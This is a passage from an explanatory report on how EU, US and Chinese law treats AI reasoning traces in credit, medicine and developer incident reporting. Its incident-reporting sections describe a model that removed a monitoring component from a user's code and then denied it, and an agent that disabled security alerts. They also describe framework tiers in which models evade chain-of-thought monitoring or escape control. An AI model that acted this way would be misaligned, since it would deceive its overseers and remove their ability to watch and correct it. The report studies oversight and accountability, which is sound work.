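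The company is also looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the trace, including activation probes and confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. These need the same retesting, since a new model has new internal states and may confess less readily. Exame reports that Pachocki has proposed limiting the progress of models until there are more reliable ways to supervise them.

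## What the law requires operators to record, watch and explain

Banks can choose whether to retest their monitors with each new model. The EU's AI Act will require them to log and monitor some of their AI systems from December 2027 at the earliest, but none of its articles mentions reasoning traces. Older rules on credit and personal data already apply, and can entitle a refused borrower to the real reasons for the refusal, which a reasoning trace can't reliably provide.

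### When a use counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to particular uses of AI, whichever model is involved. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

- **It has a listed use.** Annex III of the Act lists uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, triaging emergency patients, and helping a judge to research or apply the law.
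- **It is part of a regulated product.** Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

The same copy of R1 would be high-risk if a city office used it to decide on housing aid, but not if a law firm used it to draft letters. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk. A system with a listed use can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk, such as when it does only a narrow preparatory task. Coding agents are not on the list, although one with the wrong permissions could delete a bank's records. The Act does not cover military uses.

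The Act distinguishes a provider, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, from a deployer, which uses it. A hospital that gives a general-purpose model a high-risk purpose can itself become a provider, which has more duties than a deployer.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new text, published by EUR-Lex, the original provider must give such a hospital technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will give. Authorities can now fine companies that break either rule.

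For a bank that builds on a closed model, this written agreement is the best place to settle who can read the traces. But the Act bases the help a supplier must give on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The leading American developers all withhold raw traces from customers, so a developer could argue that it doesn't owe the bank access to them.

### Is a trace a log?

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these logs: identifying risks, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. These include the times of each use and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the Act offers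 no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls, and data protection law can shorten the period.

No provision requires anyone to keep a trace as such. One could argue that traces are logs because they help to identify risks, especially if a monitor already reads them to do so. But "events" more naturally means actions such as receiving an application, calling a tool or returning a score. Until a regulator or court settles the question, a deployer that can read its traces should probably treat them as logs, because it can delete a trace later but can't recover one it never stored.

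The limit to logs under one's own control could matter more than the definition. The table assumes that traces do count as logs.

| Set-up | Who can read the trace | Who must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital runs R1 on its own servers | The hospital | The hospital |
| A bank uses a closed model and receives only summaries | The developer | Possibly nobody |
| A bank's software receives the reasoning in encrypted form | The developer | The bank, which can't read it |

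In the second row, the bank doesn't control the trace, and the developer has no duty under Article 19 unless it also provides the high-risk system.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models and to those models' chains of thought, where these exist. The commitment helps outsiders test a model, but it doesn't require the developer to store the chain of thought behind a particular customer's loan decision.

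The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, order a company to explain its system and keep any data needed to check compliance. This power mainly covers systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms. It excludes medical devices, systems for the administration of justice and many systems that banks provide, so national authorities would have to act in most of the high-stakes cases. An order can't recover traces that have already been deleted.

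### Oversight, monitoring and serious incidents

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A readable reasoning trace may help them interpret the output, but it could also worsen this bias if it is persuasive.

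The deployer must then assign competent people to oversee the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies would offer an organisational chart as proof. It argues that better evidence is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A city office where a clerk approves R1's recommendations without opening the files could still produce an organisational chart, but it couldn't produce a record of what happened when R1 behaved abnormally.

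Under Article 26, deployers must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions for use, so the quality of the monitoring depends partly on those instructions. Banks can meet this duty more easily, by following the governance rules in financial services law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Those rules cover a bank's internal controls in general, so a bank may be able to follow them without checking whether a new model is harder to monitor.

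Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on this, with an optional template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission will have limited material to draw on, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST, say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage.

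Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to VDE, a deployer that discovers one must first tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. Article 73 gives the provider up to 15 days to report to the authority, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authority, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. The developer of a closed model might update or retire it in the meantime, so the provider needs a contract that lets it freeze the version involved.

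### Which duties apply now

The July amendment moved some dates and left others alone.

| Duty | Listed uses, such as credit | Regulated products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, human oversight and deployers' monitoring (Articles 12, 14, 19, 26) | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Providers' monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72, 73) | Since 2 August 2026, on paper | Since 2 August 2026, on paper |
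| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Since 2 August 2026, on paper | No such right |

The amendment postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in a later chapter, so they kept the original date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives as 2 August 2026.

But these three articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems yet. It could also rely on Article 111, under which the Act covers a high-risk system already in service before the new rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. On that wording, a loan system running today would stay outside these duties until such a change. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030 even if the designs don't change.

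Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this exemption depends on when the first unit of the same type and model reached the market. A private clinic that installed an R1-based system in 2025 could keep using it unchanged for years. A bank that depends on a closed model has less choice, because developers retire models and the replacement may count as a significant change. The exemption could therefore reward organisations for keeping old models, including ones whose faults researchers have since documented.

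### The reasons for a refused loan

Article 86 will give people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must be good enough for the person to challenge the decision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides for an explanation.

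The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already requires explanations of some decisions, and the AI Act does not change that. In the leading case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had assessed her finances automatically. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

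The court added that a complex formula would not be enough, because the customer has to be able to understand the explanation. It suggested that a company might instead explain how much different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

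The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. If a loan officer really weighs the model's advice against other evidence, the right may not apply. Article 86 is broader in this respect, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes based on a system's output.

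In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or a low score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that the complexity of an algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from explaining its decision. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the regulation itself.

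A bank might want to copy the reasons from the model's trace into the refusal letter. In a hypothetical case, the reason for refusal in the trace is that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The bank then runs her application 100 times unchanged and 100 times with each of two changes.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 92 |
| Debts reduced by a third | 89 |
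| Different postcode | 24 |

Reducing the debts made almost no difference, while changing the postcode turned most refusals into approvals. A letter giving her debts as the reason would sound plausible but would probably be wrong. The hint tests showed that models often leave out what changed their answers, so a bank can't assume that a trace gives the reasons such a rule requires. Changing one factor at a time is close to what the EU court suggested, but it isn't conclusive, because a larger cut in debts might have mattered, or the two factors might work together.

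If postcodes in that city correlate with ethnicity, the bank may also be discriminating, which a better letter can't fix. In that case, it should stop using the model for these decisions while it investigates.

A trace has other weaknesses as an explanation. It records only one run, and another run on the same application may produce different reasoning. It may also be far too long for an applicant to follow. And if a loan officer made the final decision for her own reasons, the trace doesn't show why the bank decided as it did. The bank could avoid much of this difficulty by using the reasoning model only to extract figures from payslips and bank statements, and a simple scorecard to make the decision. The reasons would then come from the scorecard, although somebody would still have to check the figures.

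### Clinical software in the United States and China

US law on medical software includes a requirement that a trace is better suited to meet. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that fails a condition may need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale.

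The FDA's guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, isn't binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law. The FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain-language description of how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and the results of its validation. It also recommends telling them about missing or unexpected patient data.

In the warfarin example, a product that showed the doctor only the summary and the answer would have hidden the fact that the kidney test was missing. Adding one line stating that the test is missing would fix this without showing the whole trace.

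The doctor only has to judge whether the evidence supports the recommendation, and even an unfaithful trace can help her do that. The bank, however, has to state the actual reasons for its decision. An unfaithful trace could therefore help to satisfy the American rule on clinical software but fail to satisfy the one on credit.

The guidance is stricter about software for urgent decisions because a clinician may not have time to check the basis for its output before acting. A tool that uses a model like o1 to warn emergency doctors at triage would have difficulty meeting the independent review condition, however clear its explanations.

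China's rules focus on who makes the decision. Wang and Zhou's *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* describes national rules from 2022 on online medical consultations, which require the treating doctor to write the prescription and forbid having AI generate it automatically. In February 2025, as hospitals were rushing to install DeepSeek, Hunan province's medical insurance bureau issued a similar ban in a notice on pharmacies. Wang and Zhou conclude that hospitals should follow the same rule, although neither text was written for a hospital running R1 on its own servers. AI may assist with diagnosis, but a qualified doctor must make the final diagnosis.

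If a locally installed DeepSeek model contributes to a misdiagnosis, Wang and Zhou expect the hospital and its doctors to be liable more often than the maker of the software. They propose judging a doctor by what a reasonable doctor would have done with the AI's recommendation, and acknowledge that working with AI makes fault harder to establish. A hospital would struggle to defend itself under that standard without a record of what the model showed the doctor and what the doctor did next.

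In March 2025, an expert group published a consensus on installing DeepSeek in hospitals. The group called on hospitals to assess their clinical needs, their data and infrastructure, and the legal and ethical risks before installing it. The consensus is voluntary, and many leading hospitals had installed a DeepSeek model before it appeared.

### What developers have to report

The laws on credit and medicine mainly bind the organisations that use or sell AI systems. Separate rules cover incidents at the companies that train the most capable models.

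| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it covers | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| US Senate bill S. 5601 | Pending in committee | Incidents at the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers that pose an acute national security risk | 72 hours |
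| Federal practices of 16 October 2026 | Voluntary | Control incidents and near-misses | Public details "as early as feasible" |

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers have to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess their risks, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

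OpenAI (2026) published such a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to show how it meets California's law and the EU code. The framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. At the second, a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At the third, monitoring the model and its trace can't reliably rule out that it has escaped human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so it is unclear how a decline in monitorability like GPT-6 Astra's would affect a release decision under the framework.

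The federal practices come from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, following a recent executive order. An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

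Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October show how these definitions differ. In one, The Vanguard USA reports, citing The Verge, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring component from a user's code and then denied it. The user hadn't asked for the removal, so it probably counts as a control incident under the federal practices. It probably doesn't meet California's definition, because removing one monitor from one program isn't close to catastrophic. OpenAI's framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as examples of severe harm.

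In the other incident, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, citing an earlier instruction not to send the team Slack messages. Whether the action was uninstructed depends on how that instruction is read. A log of the agent's actions would show only that the alerts stopped. To learn why, investigators would need the instruction and preferably the trace. The practices don't explicitly rely on traces, but their central definition depends on whether an action was uninstructed, which traces often help to establish.

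The practices are not legally binding, but they cover evidence in more detail than the state laws do. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should preserve model weights and the affected environments as needed for an investigation. Before restarting agents, developers should check that monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also recommend independent auditors and shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

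TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices are written for the laboratories and offer little to the companies that the laboratories' agents attack. It also criticises the practices for excluding agents that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions. The first objection is fair. A victim such as Hugging Face has its own server logs, and the piece recommends checking an agent's account of its actions against such logs.

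NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, including which forensic evidence to keep, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Any resulting guidance could settle whether American investigators should expect to find a reasoning trace in the records.

### How long to keep a trace

The main argument for keeping traces is that people often discover harm late. TechRadar's piece lists a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days. Google took about four months to confirm another breach. An organisation that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost the evidence in all three cases. The EU's six-month minimum would have preserved it, but it can take years for a patient to learn of a missed cancer or a borrower to learn of discrimination.

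In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. If a loan officer reads a model's trace before deciding, the trace arguably counts as such information. Regulation B predates reasoning models by decades, but of these rules it probably comes closest to requiring a bank to keep a trace.

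For most deployers, storage cost is a weak objection to keeping reasoning traces. A trace of 25,000 tokens is about 100 kilobytes, so a bank making a million loan decisions a year would need about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A developer that runs agents for days would pay more, since ten million transcripts of 5 million tokens each would fill about 200 terabytes before compression.

Privacy is the stronger objection to keeping traces. A trace repeats the facts in a patient's or borrower's file and may add guesses. If a model speculates that a gap in a borrower's employment was due to illness, the bank holds a statement about her health that she never made and that may be false. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and possible future use is a weak purpose. The borrower can also ask to see her data and have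 errors corrected.

The amended AI Act allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as religion or ethnicity, to detect bias in high-risk systems, but only if invented or anonymised data isn't enough. A bank, for example, can test for religious bias by changing the religion on invented applications, without collecting anyone's real religion.

Stored traces are also a security risk. A trace may contain passwords the agent came across, and a hospital's archive of traces would be valuable to blackmailers. Some customers of closed models reduce this risk by having the developer retain nothing, but they then lose the only readable copy of the trace.

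A European bank could reasonably delete the traces of uncontested approvals after six months, keep those of refusals until the time limit for legal claims has passed, and keep anything involved in a complaint or alert until the case is closed. It should remove passwords before storing the traces and record who opens each file. IAPP says many companies have retention policies but can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The bank should therefore practise retrieving one.

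Deleting records can conflict with the write-once storage that protects them from tampering. The bank can encrypt each trace with a different key and store the keys separately. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key, which makes the trace unreadable without altering the archive.
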